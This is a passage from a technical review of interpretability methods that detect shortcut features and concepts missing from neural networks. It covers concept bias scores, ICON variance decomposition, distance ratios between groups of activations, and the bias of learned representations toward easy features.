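If the step switches a concept on in 70% of the wrongly rejected images and off in 60% of the wrongly accepted ones, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the patches that most activated such concepts averaged more than 80% background. An automatic labelling tool described them with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds.

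They then removed the flagged concepts from the activations without retraining the network.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network was using the flagged concepts. But on Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out images. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the colour directions were entangled with digit shapes.

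The method also raises false alarms. In networks trained on digits without a colour bias, it flagged between one and two concepts on average, and removing them reduced worst-group accuracy. One possible reason is that a network can also make mistakes by failing to detect the essential concept. The gradient step would then add that concept and raise its bias score.

The method can also miss shortcuts. It needs enough errors to analyse, and the shortcut must appear in the held-out images. Gender in CelebA is spread over the whole face, so no single concept vector matched it well. The method found partial cues instead, such as hair shape and eye make-up. For the digit 9, whose usual colour was grey, it found no shortcut in any of ten runs. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treated grey as the default and did not encode it strongly.

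### Variance that the listed concepts leave unexplained

Another approach, Rane and colleagues' ICON decomposition, measures how much of a layer's variance a list of labelled concepts fails to explain. It requires concept labels, but it can indicate that the list is incomplete.

The method puts the layer's activations in one table, *H*, and the concept labels and the class label in another, *C*. Partial least squares finds weight vectors *u* and *v*, each of length 1, that maximize the covariance between *Hu* and *Cv*, the weighted sums of the tables' columns. It subtracts what these sums account for and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

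The method then divides the variance of each activation sum *Hu* among the original concepts. It adds concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight in *v*, and credits each with only the extra variance it explains. Suppose a layer encodes a person's sex but not their income, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Income alone would appear to explain 36% of the variance in the direction that encodes sex, but it adds nothing once sex is in the regression. The variance that remains after all the concepts and the class label are included is the *unexplained share*.

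Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. In the last hidden layer, the error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, ordinary regression did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

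They also applied the method to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. Sex explained more of the variance in the network's output than any other listed concept, and the drinking label explained almost no additional variance once the regression included sex. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex did not predict drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the original network had learned little about drinking itself, although the smaller training sample may also have reduced the retrained network's accuracy.

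In a network that predicted age from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the output's variance, and 22% remained unexplained by age or any of the 30 listed concepts. Rane and colleagues note that this unexplained variance could come from an unlisted shortcut or a nonlinear encoding. Much of it may be ordinary prediction error, because the network's predictions explained only 75% of the variance in age.

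A large unexplained share means that the network encodes something missing from the list. A concept that the network doesn't encode adds no variance to its activations, so a large share does not mean that the network lacks a concept.

### Why the candidates must come from outside the network

The same limit applies to any search through a network's own activations, because such a search can only return patterns that occur in them. If nothing in the activations varies with a concept, no search of them can find a pattern that represents it. A search may reveal that a network uses water to recognise waterbirds, but it cannot identify "has webbed feet" as a concept the network lacks.

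An analyst might notice that the concept vectors for "waterbird" show waves and coasts but no birds. This suggests a missing concept only to someone who already knows that waterbirds are birds. If the label also merges albatrosses with mallards, an analyst unfamiliar with birds would have no reason to look for a distinction between the two.

A person or a second model must therefore supply the candidates. ConceptScope can serve as the second model because its concepts come from CLIP rather than the network under test. An analyst could use it to find concepts that vary within or between classes and have a person check its labels on a sample of images. The analyst could then fit a probe for each concept to the network's activations, using the testing procedure described earlier. Concepts that CLIP separates well and the network does not are the best candidates for missing concepts.

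The second model also lacks some concepts, and two models trained on similar data may lack the same ones. For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the autoencoder on such images, starting from a more suitable model, or both.

### Distances between groups

An analyst with two groups of examples might compare distances in activation space instead of fitting a probe. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, divide the average distance between examples from different groups by the average distance between examples from the same group. A ratio of 1 means examples from different groups are, on average, no further apart than examples from the same group.

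They applied this to two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, using 100 texts per group. They averaged each text's final-layer activations over its tokens and defined the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their averages.

| Groups of texts | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
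| Hateful tweets and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that the distinction between hateful and other tweets collapses in both models. They also compared how activations vary together within each group, and the groups differed significantly in GPT-OSS-20B but not in BERT-large. They acknowledge that classification may still be possible despite poor separation on these measures.

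Two groups can be almost perfectly linearly separable even when the ratio is very close to 1. Suppose they form Gaussian clouds in 2,048 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. The squared distance between two points averages 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 within a cloud and 4,096 + 6² = 4,132 between clouds, so typical distances are 64 and 64.28. The ratio is about 1.004, but the separation *s* is 6, so the best linear AUC is Φ(6/√2) = 0.99999.

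The distance adds up the noise in all 2,048 dimensions, whereas a probe can use the single direction in which the groups differ. In *m* dimensions, the ratio is about √(1 + *s*²/(2*m*)) for ordinary distances. For cosine distances, it is about 1 + *s*²/(2*m*) if vectors in the two groups have similar lengths.

| Separation *s* in 2,048 dimensions | Ratio of ordinary distances | Ratio of cosine distances | Best linear AUC |
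|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0005 | 1.001 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.002 | 1.004 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.004 | 1.009 | 0.99999 |

The ratio of 1.012 for the tweets is higher than any in this table. A probe could still fail, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the shift between the groups may lie in a direction with high variance. Fitting a probe and testing it on new tweets would show whether it works. The labels may also be part of the problem, since one of the paper's examples of a hateful tweet is "Worship of dictator trump."

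A high ratio can also mislead. The computer science texts were mostly definitions and the Shakespeare texts were famous lines from the plays, so the groups differed in style and vocabulary as well as subject. The ratio of 1.4 cannot show which of these differences the model represents.

### Why easy features dominate searches based on variance

A search can also miss a concept because the concept accounts for little of a layer's variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of the same input, so that no feature could be a shortcut for another. In one experiment, the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature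 explained much more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions in which the activations varied most and saw two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. An analyst could miss the hard feature in this plot, even though shifting the activations along its direction changed the network's answers about it, and took a smaller shift than for the easy feature. A concept's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its separability, as in the earlier example of one unit for bird type among 99 unrelated ones.

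Lampinen and colleagues also compared features present in 10% of the examples with equally difficult ones present in 50%. The rarer features explained less variance, even though the network learned all of them. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature with frequency *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If two features shift the activations by the same amount, one present in 10% of examples produces 36% as much variance as one present in 50%.

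Networks are often, but not always, biased towards easy features. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. In one set of image experiments, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard features.

This affects the searches described above, because non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders both minimise squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a hard or rare concept adds little to that error, so a search limited to ten concept vectors may omit a concept that the network encodes well. ICON decomposition would also give such a concept a small share. Looking beyond the strongest directions can help, since Lampinen and colleagues found the hard feature in later principal components. If a person or a second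 model has already suggested the concept, a probe can test for it directly, even if the concept explains little variance.
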